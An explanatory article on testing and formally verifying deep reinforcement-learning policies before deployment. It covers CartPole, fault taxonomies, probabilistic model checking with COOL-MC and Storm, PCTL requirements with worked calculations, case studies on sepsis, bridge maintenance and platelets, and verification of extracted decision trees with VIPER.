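# Testing and formally verifying deep reinforcement-learning policies before deployment

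## What can be wrong with a learned policy, and what can be checked before it is used?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program trains a neural network to choose the actions. The trained network is a policy, a rule that takes in the current state and returns an action. Researchers have trained such policies to fly drones, time traffic lights, manage power grids and steer high-altitude balloons.

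Nobody writes out a learned policy's behaviour line by line, and reading the network's weights tells an engineer very little about what the policy will do. Checks before deployment therefore come from two older fields. Software testing runs the policy and looks for failures, while formal verification tries to prove, on a mathematical model, that failures of a given kind cannot happen. Most research on testing these systems is recent. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) found 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, 57% of them from 2023 and 2024.

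### CartPole

Much of that work uses one small task. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page from a widely used open-source library of training environments, gives the details. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

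Formally, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and R gives the reward. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. The four numbers of CartPole satisfy this, but the cart's position and the pole's angle alone would not, because a pole at 3° may be falling or on its way back up.

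CartPole's physics is deterministic, so for each state and action, P assigns probability 1 to a single next state. Only the starting state is random, and the simulator draws each of its four numbers uniformly from between −0.05 and 0.05.

Training is a loop between the network and the environment, the program that simulates the cart and pole. In deep Q-learning (DQN), a common algorithm, the network takes in the four numbers and outputs two estimates of the total discounted reward to come, one for a push left and one for a push right. The training program usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to learn where other actions lead. The environment then moves one step forward and returns the new state and the reward. The program stores this experience and adjusts the network's weights so that the estimate for the action it took moves closer to the reward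 it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When an attempt ends, the environment resets and another begins. Eventually the developer stops training, switches off the random moves and freezes the weights, which gives the network that would be deployed.

A run is one attempt, from a starting state to an end. Testing a policy means choosing where runs begin. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a test case as the starting configuration of the environment and change nothing after the policy's first move, so that the scenario stays realistic. The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed. CartPole has a simple oracle: a run passes if it lasts 500 steps and fails if the pole or the cart goes past its limit before then.

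### What the average reward leaves unseen

The usual evaluation runs the policy many times from random starting states, adds up the reward in each run and reports the mean. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) observe in *CORE-RL* that expected return under ordinary test conditions is still the main measure of performance. For CartPole, Gymnasium sets the passing threshold at a mean of 475 out of 500.

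A policy that balances the pole for all 500 steps in 94% of runs and drops it at step 100 in the other 6% has a mean score of 0.94 × 500 + 0.06 × 100 = 476, enough to pass the benchmark. That failure rate would matter in a vehicle, though it hardly matters on a benchmark.

Rare failures take many runs to find, even if a tester counts failures instead of averaging rewards. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. That chance drops to 5% when N is about 3/p, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes only 299 runs without a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid, trained at DeepMind to stand without falling, that fell once in about 110,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which was more than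 training had used. The paper also compares 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

The mean also leaves out whatever the reward does not measure. GS and colleagues trained twelve policies, using four algorithms on each of three simulated robot tasks, and ran each policy 10,000 times. They scored whether the policy finished the task separately from whether it stayed within a budget for unsafe behaviour. Four of the twelve policies finished the task in every run but each exceeded the safety budget in between 11% and 20% of runs, so a buyer who saw only the task results would have had no warning of the unsafe behaviour. The overruns are not very surprising, since the two algorithms used to train those four policies do not include the safety cost in what they optimise.

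In CartPole the reward is uninformative for another reason. Every run that lasts to step 500 earns exactly 500, as Lin and colleagues point out, so a run in which the pole tilted to 11.9° and barely recovered scores the same as one in which it never moved. The score therefore doesn't help a tester find weak spots.

The average also depends on which runs went into it. CartPole's starts fall within ±0.05 by default, and a mean over that range is no evidence about a cart that starts at 1.5 and is already rolling. On real hardware, even the default range can be hard to maintain. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes training on a physical CartPole, where each evaluation began from wherever the last training attempt had left the cart. As training went on, the pauses for updating the network grew longer and the free-swinging pole lost more energy during them. Later policies therefore probably faced harder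 starts, which partly explains why the measured costs favoured the earlier ones.

### Faults and failures

Software engineers distinguish between failures and faults. A failure is something that happens in a run, such as the pole falling or the car hitting the wall. A fault is a defect in what people built, and it may or may not lead to failures. Faults can occur in four places.

A policy can be faulty because its reward is wrong, even when training works as it should. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose reward puts too much weight on landing quickly, so the policy learns to hit the ground at high speed.

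A fault in a learned policy can come from the training code or its settings, such as the discount factor γ. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the step on which the pole falls. If a developer sets γ to 0, the network has nothing to learn, because a push in either direction always gives a reward of 1.

The fault can be in the environment. When CartPole cuts a run off at step 500, the pole is still up, and the environment should report a time limit, not a fall. If it reports a fall, the training program treats a well-balanced pole as leading to no further reward. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) reports a related defect in version 1.3 of the Gymnasium library. Under one reset mode, Gymnasium left the first reward out of its statistics for every run after an environment's first, so a perfect CartPole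 score of 500 in a later run would have been logged as 499.

The fault can also be in the trained policy itself, even when every earlier stage is sound. In that case, the network has learned a bad action for states it rarely visited during training. These states need not look difficult. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy handled a hard situation and then failed an easier one.

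*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a dozen sources of trouble, including the evaluation protocol, the safety layer and the deployment pipeline. No single check can cover them all. For example, a tester who uses reward to judge whether the policy behaves correctly cannot find a fault in the reward itself. If the policy is tested in the same simulator that trained it, the test has every fault that the simulator has.

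A fault does not always cause a failure. Gou and Lu deliberately corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program in hundreds of training runs on four simulated tasks. Of the 728 corrupted runs whose learning curves looked normal, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below those from clean training. The tasks were forgiving and gave frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu doubt that the result carries over to harder ones. Still, a good score is weak evidence that the code is right. A failure can also occur without any fault. For example, no policy can save a run in which the cart starts next to the edge and is moving outwards fast.

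### What developers actually get wrong

Two groups have tried to find out which faults occur in practice, both by reading what programmers post online when they are stuck.

For *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) reviewed 761 items: 329 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 432 closed issues from the GitHub pages of four software frameworks. They excluded most of these, such as ordinary coding mistakes and bugs in the frameworks, and sorted the 27 faults they found specific to deep reinforcement learning into 11 types. Three types concern the exchange with the environment (forgetting to reset it, for instance), two concern exploration, four concern updating the networks, and two concern the network's output layer.

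One of the 27 is a CartPole program whose author complained that the reward had got stuck at a low level. This happened because the program always took the action its network rated highest, so it never gathered the experience that would have corrected the ratings. The accepted answer was to take a random action with probability 2^(−n/30), where n is the number of runs so far. This probability is 1 at the start, one half by run 30 and about one in a thousand by run 300.

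To validate the list, Nikanjam and colleagues wrote to 210 developers and researchers, of whom 19 answered. At least 37% of them had encountered each type of fault, and 89% had encountered missing exploration, which 63% rated both serious and hard to fix. The sample is too small to put much weight on the percentages, but the answers suggest that the fault types are real and not limited to a single forum.

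Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) also studied such faults in *μPRL*, using a larger sample than Nikanjam's. The faults in Nikanjam's study come mostly from people who write a learning algorithm from scratch, whereas Thomas and colleagues looked for the faults of people who apply a reliable existing implementation to an engineering problem. They collected 1,120 issues, code changes and commit messages from 43 GitHub projects that use Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of such implementations, and 1,667 posts from Stack Overflow and two sister sites. Two people labelled each item. Their agreement was poor at first (0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.926 after discussion, which suggests that deciding what counts as a fault takes considerable judgement.

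The result was 48 fault types in eight groups: reward function, training process, inference, environment setup, replay buffer (the store of past experience), network updates, exploration and regularisation. Only six of Nikanjam's 11 types reappear among them, one under a new name. Most of the new types concern design and configuration. For example, a developer may give the reward only at the end of a run, so that the network rarely gets a signal, or may leave out part of the state that the policy needs, such as the two velocities in CartPole. Inference faults can occur even when training goes well. A policy that learned to choose among actions with certain probabilities may do worse if it is deployed with a setting that always takes the most likely one. From this list, Thomas and colleagues derived 15 mutation operators, which are rules for deliberately introducing realistic faults.

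Both lists have gaps because of how the faults were collected. They include only faults that bothered somebody enough to write about them, and questions from forums also needed an accepted answer. Nikanjam and colleagues kept 329 forum questions and set aside 1,743 that had no accepted answer. Thomas and colleagues also required an accepted answer, and on GitHub they looked only at users of one library. The lists also differ in what they count as a fault. Three of the 19 survey respondents said that the first list lacked problems with defining the task and its reward. Nikanjam and colleagues replied that these were not directly faults in programs, but the second list has a separate group for the reward function.

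Silent faults are probably the largest gap in the lists. The Gymnasium defect raised no error and left nothing obviously wrong on the screen. Even if a user had noticed and reported it, the first list would not have included it, because that list leaves out faults in the frameworks. Neither list covers much of the fourth place, the network that has learned the wrong thing in some rarely visited state, because programmers don't post about faults they don't know they have. The lists are good evidence that certain faults occur, but poor evidence of how often they occur or what share of all faults they make up.

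### The families of check

Marzari and colleagues separate methods that check a single decision of the network from methods that follow the policy and its environment over many steps. A single-decision check on CartPole might establish that the network pushes right in every state where the pole leans right by 5° to 10° and is still falling. A policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail, because small errors add up over a long run. Methods that follow whole runs account for this buildup, but they need far more computation and a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues also distinguish formal guarantees, which cover every case in the model, from probabilistic ones, which leave a stated chance of error.

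Two of the families below, coverage and mutation testing, evaluate the tests rather than the policy. An engineer can use them to judge how much to trust a test report that shows no failures.

| Family of check | What it examines | What it needs | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random runs | Typical performance | A simulator | The mean is above the bar for the kinds of start in the sample |
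| Model checking | Every state the policy can reach in a model of the task | A formal model with probabilities, and the policy's action in each state | The requirement holds in the model |
| Neural-network verification, one decision | The network's output over a whole region of inputs | The network's weights and a precise property | No input in the region leads to a forbidden action; later steps remain open |
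| Neural-network verification, many steps | All runs from a set of starting states | The weights, and equations or bounds for the environment | No run of the modelled system reaches an unsafe state within the time the proof covers |
| Search for failing runs | Runs from starting configurations chosen to be troublesome | A simulator and a test oracle | The search found no failure within its budget |
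| State-space coverage | The tests | A record of the states the tests visited | The tests reached a given share of the states, by one way of counting |
| Mutation testing | The tests | The training code, and computing time to train faulty copies | The tests can tell the original from a given share of the faulty copies |
| Code and environment checks | The training program and the data it exchanges with the environment | Source code, or records from both sides of the exchange | No known fault pattern in the code, or no mismatch between the records |

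## How does a model checker compute the probability that a policy fails?

A model checker calculates the probability that a policy fails, whereas running the policy many times only gives an estimate. The checker uses a model that lists the states of the task and the probability of each move between them, and it solves one equation per state. Getting the equations is harder than solving them, because somebody has to write the model and a program has to determine what the neural network does in every state that the policy can reach.

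The open-source program COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this for neural policies and passes the result to Storm, a general-purpose model checker for systems that involve chance. Dennis Gross, the tool's first author, also wrote the case studies below, so they show what the tool can do when its developer uses it.

### The induced Markov chain

An MDP leaves one thing open in each state, namely which action comes next. A fixed policy π settles that, and only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain ⟨S, s₀, P_π, L⟩. The states S are those of the MDP, s₀ is the one in which runs begin, and L attaches labels such as "goal" or "crash" to states. The transition probabilities come from the MDP, with the policy's action filled in:

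P_π(s, s′) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

The model checker does not need the reward to compute this probability, as Gross notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), so a badly designed reward cannot distort the result. However, the person who writes the requirement can still get it wrong.

The formula works only for memoryless policies, whose action depends on the current state alone. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) describes the general case, in which a policy with memory produces a chain with a separate state for every possible history. Histories get longer with every step, so the chain has infinitely many states. COOL-MC therefore accepts only memoryless policies. A developer can add the remembered information to the state, as Gross suggests in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies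 with COOL-MC* (2026), but this increases the number of states.

### Requirements in PCTL

A requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) bounds the probability that a run has a given property. It has the form Pr≤p(ψ) or Pr≥p(ψ), where Pr stands for probability, ψ describes the property, and p is the bound, a number between 0 and 1.

The operator ◇ means "eventually". A run satisfies ◇ crash if it ever reaches a state labeled "crash", so Pr≤0.01(◇ crash) requires the probability of ever crashing to be at most 1%. This property doesn't require the robot to make progress, so a robot that never moves would probably satisfy it.

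The operator U means "until", and ¬ means "not". A run satisfies φ U ψ if it reaches a state where ψ holds and φ holds in every state before that. Gross gives the example Pr≥0.99(¬collision U goal), which requires that, with probability at least 99%, the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way. The motionless robot fails this requirement because it never arrives. Collisions after the robot reaches the goal don't count. A reward function cannot express this requirement directly, because penalising collisions only trades them off against progress.

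Both operators can have a time limit. For example, ◇≤200 empty holds for a run that reaches an "empty" state within 200 steps. The limit matters for tasks with no natural end. If a policy has some fixed chance of crashing in every stretch of 1,000 steps, however small, it will eventually crash with probability 1, so only the probability of crashing within a time limit can distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

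Storm also accepts a query without a bound, written Pr=?(◇ crash), and returns the probability itself.

### A crash probability worked by hand

Suppose a policy starts in state s₀. From there, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and enters a risky state s₁ with probability 0.1. From s₁, it returns to s₀ with probability 0.7, reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and crashes with probability 0.1. The run ends when the policy reaches the goal or crashes. The requirement, Pr≤0.01(◇ crash), is that the probability of eventually crashing is at most 0.01.

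Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of eventually crashing from s₀ and s₁. Each one is an average over what can happen next:

p₀ = 0.1 p₁

p₁ = 0.7 p₀ + 0.1

Putting the second equation into the first gives p₀ = 0.07 p₀ + 0.01, so p₀ = 0.01 / 0.93 ≈ 0.0108. The policy crashes with a probability of about 1.08%, so it fails the requirement. Counting only the direct route to the crash would give 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and the policy would wrongly pass. The remaining 0.08 percentage points come from runs that recover from s₁ and then slip again. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to tell 1.08% from 1%.

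For a requirement with a time limit, the calculation goes one step at a time. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, give the standard recursion. Let xₙ(s) be the probability of crashing within n steps from s. With no steps left, it is 1 in the crash state and 0 everywhere else. For each extra step, in any state other than the crash state,

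xₙ₊₁(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) · xₙ(s′), summed over all next states s′.

In the example, xₙ(s₀) is 0 for one step, 0.01 for two or three steps, 0.0107 for four or five, and 0.01075 for six. So "at most 1% within three steps" just holds, but "at most 1% within four steps" fails. With more steps, the values keep rising towards the 0.0108 from the equations.

Real models have too many states to solve by hand. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), the checker first simplifies the model, then solves the equations to a guaranteed precision with heavily optimised routines. The remaining numerical error matters only when a probability is almost exactly on the bound, as in the three-step case.

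The numbers that go into the model matter much more. If the true chance of slipping into s₁ is 0.08 instead of 0.1, the first equation becomes p₀ = 0.08 p₁, which gives p₀ ≈ 0.0085, and the policy meets the requirement instead of failing it. Storm also accepts a range for a transition probability. With a range of 0.08 to 0.1 here, the crash probability would lie between 0.85% and 1.08%, and we would not know whether the policy passes.

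Suppose that s₁ also has a second action, which crashes with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches the goal. The policy never takes this action, but the MDP includes it. Given only the MDP, a model checker can compute the lowest and highest crash probabilities over all possible policies, which are 0.0108 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The lower bound shows that every policy fails the 1% requirement. But the two bounds can't show whether this policy meets a requirement of "at most 2%", because some policies meet it and others don't. For that, the checker also needs the action that the network chooses in s₁.

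### How COOL-MC builds the chain

COOL-MC works with two separate descriptions of the task. One is a training environment that follows the conventions of OpenAI Gym, the forerunner of Gymnasium. The other is an MDP in PRISM, a modelling language in which each command has an action, a condition and a list of possible outcomes. The first move of the example, with the goal as state 2, would be:

`[go] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);`

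From there the procedure has five steps.

1. The developer trains the policy in the environment and freezes its weights.
2. COOL-MC takes the initial state of the PRISM model, converts it into the network's input format and asks the network for an action.
3. It looks up that action in the PRISM model and adds every state that can follow, with its probability. It leaves out whatever the other actions would have led to.
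4. It does the same for each new state until no new ones turn up. It goes no further from states that already settle the question, such as a crash.
5. Storm solves the equations for the finished chain.

COOL-MC queries the network once per state and uses only the action it returns, so the network can have any number of layers and neurons. In step 3, the network may pick an action that the model does not allow in that state. Gross explains that COOL-MC then takes the first permitted action in alphabetical order. The result therefore holds for the network together with this rule, and a deployed controller that handles forbidden actions differently may fail at a different rate.

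COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the PRISM model. The developer has to make sure that both describe the same task, because the program does not check this. In one experiment, Gross and colleagues trained a policy to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid with its size settings at 4 and no slipping, then checked it on a 10 × 10 grid where moves sometimes fail. This is a legitimate test, but the resulting probability applies only to the second grid. Similarly, if COOL-MC proves that a policy crashes with probability at most 1%, that bound holds only for the PRISM model. Developers who have only a PRISM model can use COOL-MC to turn it into the training environment as well. The training environment then matches the PRISM model, but both may still differ from the real world.

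Judging a computed probability also requires something to compare it with. Gross and colleagues trained a policy for 100,000 runs on Frozen Lake, a small grid of slippery ice with holes in it, and COOL-MC computed a probability of 0.18 that the policy falls into the water. A policy that heads for the goal can hardly do better, because in Gross's later model of the same task, no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822.

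Counting how often the network picks a good action can be a very misleading substitute for computing this probability, as an experiment in the same paper by Gross shows. The task was a taxi that had to finish two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. A language model wrote the weights of a small policy network directly, with no training. One such network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states and still met the requirement with probability 1. After a round of corrections, it chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states and met the requirement with probability 0. Most of the early mistakes were in states that the taxi never visited, but the few that remained must have included one that no run could avoid.

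The check also covers only behavior up to the goal set in the requirement. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Two of the six completed the third job with probability 0. The two-job check could not have detected these failures, because they occur after the second job is complete.

### Policies that choose at random

Some training algorithms produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and then draws one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that several of the studies below use, is one of these. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build the chain for such a policy by taking a weighted average over its actions:

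P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a.

If the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to state B with probability 0.2, that action contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

The original COOL-MC followed only the most likely action in each state. This keeps the chain small, but the chain then describes a different policy. In the worked example with a 0.08 chance of slipping into s₁, suppose the policy takes the safer action there 90% of the time and the riskier one otherwise. Following only the safer action gives a crash probability of 0.85%, which passes, but weighting both actions by their probabilities gives p₁ = 0.63 p₀ + 0.13 and a crash probability of 1.10%, which fails.

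Gross and Spieker compared the two approaches on three simple games.

| Game and query | Most likely action only | Whole stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

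In two of the games, the shortcut gave the same answer in far less time. In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall while objects fall, it gave the opposite answer. The query has no time limit, so a rare unlucky move that can keep recurring is probably enough to make a collision certain eventually. The collision probability of 1.0 does not mean that the player collides often.

The model checker should analyze the Markov chain that the policy produces as it will run once deployed. A chain built from only the most likely action in each state is exact if the deployed controller always takes that action. If the controller instead picks its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, this shortcut can pass a policy that is sure to fail.

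### Sepsis, bridges and blood platelets

Three case studies from 2026 apply COOL-MC to problems closer to real use. In each, Gross also used Storm to solve the full MDP, so the trained policy can be compared with the best possible one.

The first concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. ICU-Sepsis is a public benchmark that models this treatment as an MDP built from the records of about 17,000 patients. It has 717 states, nearly all of them clusters of similar patient conditions, and 25 actions, one for each combination of five fluid dose levels and five vasopressor dose levels. The network takes 47 features of each state as input.

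Gross found that the probability of survival in this model ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best. The trained policy reached that maximum, as expected, because Gross had first trained the network to copy Storm's optimal policy and then, during further training, replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Under any policy, at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state of low blood pressure. The chain kept all 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

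With probability 0.216, the patient survives without the policy ever giving treatment, and with probability 0.541, the policy at some point gives the maximum dose of fluids with no vasopressors. Gross then disconnected the network's inputs one at a time, rebuilding the chain and recomputing survival each time. Removing the total fluid dose of the previous four hours reduced survival the most, and a second method ranked the same input as most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose with little regard to the patient's condition. This does no harm in the model, where survival is already at its maximum, but it would be worrying in a hospital because it might harm other patients. The benchmark's creators also warn against using it to guide medical practice.

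*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and the bridges share a budget of 10 units that is renewed every four years. Each year, the policy chooses nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. The chain for the main query had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole check took 51 seconds.

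| Event within the 20 years | Probability under the trained policy |
|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.119 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.362 |
| The budget runs out | 0.0000012 |

The best achievable value for each of the four is zero. Gross's example requirement of "at most 5% failure" would therefore pass a policy that lets bridges fail when it has money left to repair them.

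Gross then looked for the reason by feeding the policy false inputs. When the network always received a year from the last four of the plan, the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. Years from the other budget periods left it unchanged, so the false input probably didn't just disrupt the network. The policy has learned to cut back on maintenance near the end of the plan. This makes sense in Gross's setup, because the policy receives no penalty if the bridge collapses in year 21. The fault is therefore in the reward and the time horizon.

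The network also responds more strongly to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of the others, even when bridge 2 is in bad shape. But replacing bridge 1's exact rating with one of three coarse grades barely changed the failure probability (0.0354), so the policy works about as well with a rough measure of that bridge's condition. All of these figures depend on deterioration rates that Gross acknowledges are largely invented.

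The third study, *COOL-MC* (2026), has the same main title but deals with a blood bank's orders of platelets, which spoil within days. Its requirements had time limits. The probability of running out of stock within 200 steps, or 100 days, was 0.029, and it kept rising as the limit increased to 400 steps. An "until" query gave a probability of 0.015 that stock would reach zero without first dropping below five units, so staff would have had no warning in about half of all stockouts. The best possible policy runs out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion.

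In all three studies, Storm could solve the full MDP and produce an optimal policy directly, and for bridges and platelets that policy was far safer than the trained network. Gross argues for training a network anyway because exact solutions become impossible as models grow, while the chain for a single policy remains manageable at larger sizes. A network can also act on patients or stock levels that the model leaves out. Both points are reasonable, but these case studies cannot confirm them because their models are small enough to solve exactly.

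### How large a model can be

Gross and colleagues support their answer with results from the grid with two moving obstacles, which they ran at three sizes on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Grid | States in full MDP | Transitions in full MDP | States in chain | Transitions in chain | Time to build chain | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118.6 million | 1,000,000 | 29.3 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
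| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 212.0 million | 1,771,561 | 52.4 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359.8 million | 2,985,984 | 89.2 million | 6,619 s | failed |

On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, but the chain for the trained policy fit in memory. Using the chain therefore helped, but only for two grid sizes. At 12 × 12, COOL-MC could still build the chain, but the check failed. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists this outcome, in which the checker runs out of resources and gives no answer, as a third possible result of model checking, alongside "satisfied" and "violated".

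The cause is state explosion, where the number of states multiplies with every variable in the model. One agent and two obstacles on an n × n grid can stand in n⁶ combinations of positions, so increasing n from 10 to 12 triples the count. Fixing the policy hardly helped, as the chain for the 10 × 10 grid has only 7% fewer states than the MDP, presumably because the obstacles wander everywhere no matter what the agent does. The memory saving came from having 75% fewer transitions. In the platelet model, fixing the policy cut the number of states from 1,684,220 to 5,209, since a sensible ordering policy never reaches most combinations of stock. How much a developer gains from fixing the policy therefore depends on how much of the task the policy controls.

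Faster hardware does not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues wrote a checker that runs on graphics processors and tried it on a toy problem in which N professors each have to answer a scheduling poll. Each professor is in one of three states, so the model has 3^N states, or 531,441 for twelve professors. Their program was much faster than Storm on this problem, but its running time still grew exponentially with N. A faster solver would also save COOL-MC little time. On the 10 × 10 grid, COOL-MC spent 93% of its time building the chain, at about 3 milliseconds per state, and only 7% solving it.

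However, the number of states does not reliably predict how long a check takes. In the bridge study, one check with a false input took 1,788 seconds for 18,218 states, while the ordinary check took 51 seconds for 27,856.

COOL-MC also requires a finite list of states and actions, which rules out CartPole as it stands, because its positions, angles and velocities are continuous. A developer could round each of the four numbers to one of 100 values, but that would give up to 100 million states, far more than the laptop could handle. At 3 milliseconds per state, building the chain could take three and a half days. Rounding would also change the model's physics slightly.

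## Does it help to extract a simpler policy and verify that instead?

COOL-MC needs a finite list of states and a policy without memory. Policy extraction, also called distillation, avoids both limits. A developer trains a simpler policy to imitate the network, then verifies the simpler policy instead. The proof is much easier, but it covers the network only if someone also proves that the two policies behave alike.

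The simpler policy is often a decision tree. Each internal node compares one number in the state with a threshold (is the pole's angle above 2°?), and each leaf specifies an action. The leaves divide the state space into boxes, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box. A verifier can take the boxes one at a time and work out which states the system can reach from each. A neural network's regions of constant action have slanted or curved edges, which are much harder to handle. Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially with the size of the network.

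Short programs and finite-state controllers are also easier to verify, because a program made of a few if-then rules gives a solver few paths to follow and a finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states. *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (2018) describes PIRL, an early method for extracting programs, which searches a small programming language for programs that reproduce the network's actions and keeps the one that earns the most reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) report in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that networks outperformed such programs even on the cart-pole task, and they chose trees instead.

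### VIPER

Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows.

1. Run the network in the environment and record each state it visits, together with the action it takes there.
2. Give every recorded state a weight, and draw a training set in which heavier states turn up more often.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the new tree. Label each state it visits with the action the network would have taken, and add these to the records.
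5. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 matters because small errors in the tree lead it into states that the network never visits, and records of the network's runs contain no examples of how to recover from those states.

The weight in step 2 measures how much a wrong action can cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

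Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and V(s) is the expected total if the network also chooses the action in s. Suppose the network's estimates in one CartPole state are 90 for a push left and 40 for a push right, and in another they are 95 and 94. The weights are the differences, 50 and 1, so the first state is 50 times as likely to enter the training set. The tree can then use its few nodes for the states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method that ran the student in the same way but weighted all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

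### What the VIPER proofs cover

| Task | Nodes in tree | Property proved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong (one paddle, no opponent) | 31, before the repair | The paddle never misses the ball | The ball starts in the upper half and has a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up for 10 steps | Linear approximation of the physics |
| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | The system settles at the upright position | Starts very close to upright; polynomial approximation of the physics |
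| Atari Pong | 769 | The action stays the same under small changes to the state | Five chosen states |

In toy Pong, the extracted tree matched the network's perfect score, but the solver found a counterexample, a starting state that breaks the requirement. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node for that case, and the solver then proved the requirement in under five seconds. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. The proof holds for games of any length because it shows that the ball always comes back up within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again.

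The original network did not fail from that starting state, so the extraction introduced the failure. The authors add that they could not tell whether the network had failures of its own.

The second cart-pole proof involves no neural network. Bastani and colleagues extracted the stable tree from a classical controller because neither the trained network nor the tree extracted from it was stable. A policy can earn full reward by keeping the pole up without ever settling. For Atari Pong they had no model of the game, so they could only check a property of single decisions. This took under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states for a comparable network and did not finish within an hour on the fifth. They also extracted a tree for a simulated running robot, but it had 9,757 nodes and they proved nothing about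 it.

Ten steps is only a fifth of a second in CartPole, and a tree verified for that long can still fail later. In the later paper *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new CartPole trees with VIPER and picked three that scored at least 490 out of 500. Their verifier confirmed all three for 10 steps but none for 200. For two of the trees, they found actual runs that fail before step 200. One of these trees fails from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a tester would need about 25 million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

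### Controllers with memory

Some tasks are partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the policy receives an observation instead of the full state. One example is CartPole without the two velocities. The policy needs memory to make up for the missing information, so developers often use a recurrent network, which carries a list of real numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. The hidden state can take infinitely many values, so the induced Markov chain is not finite.

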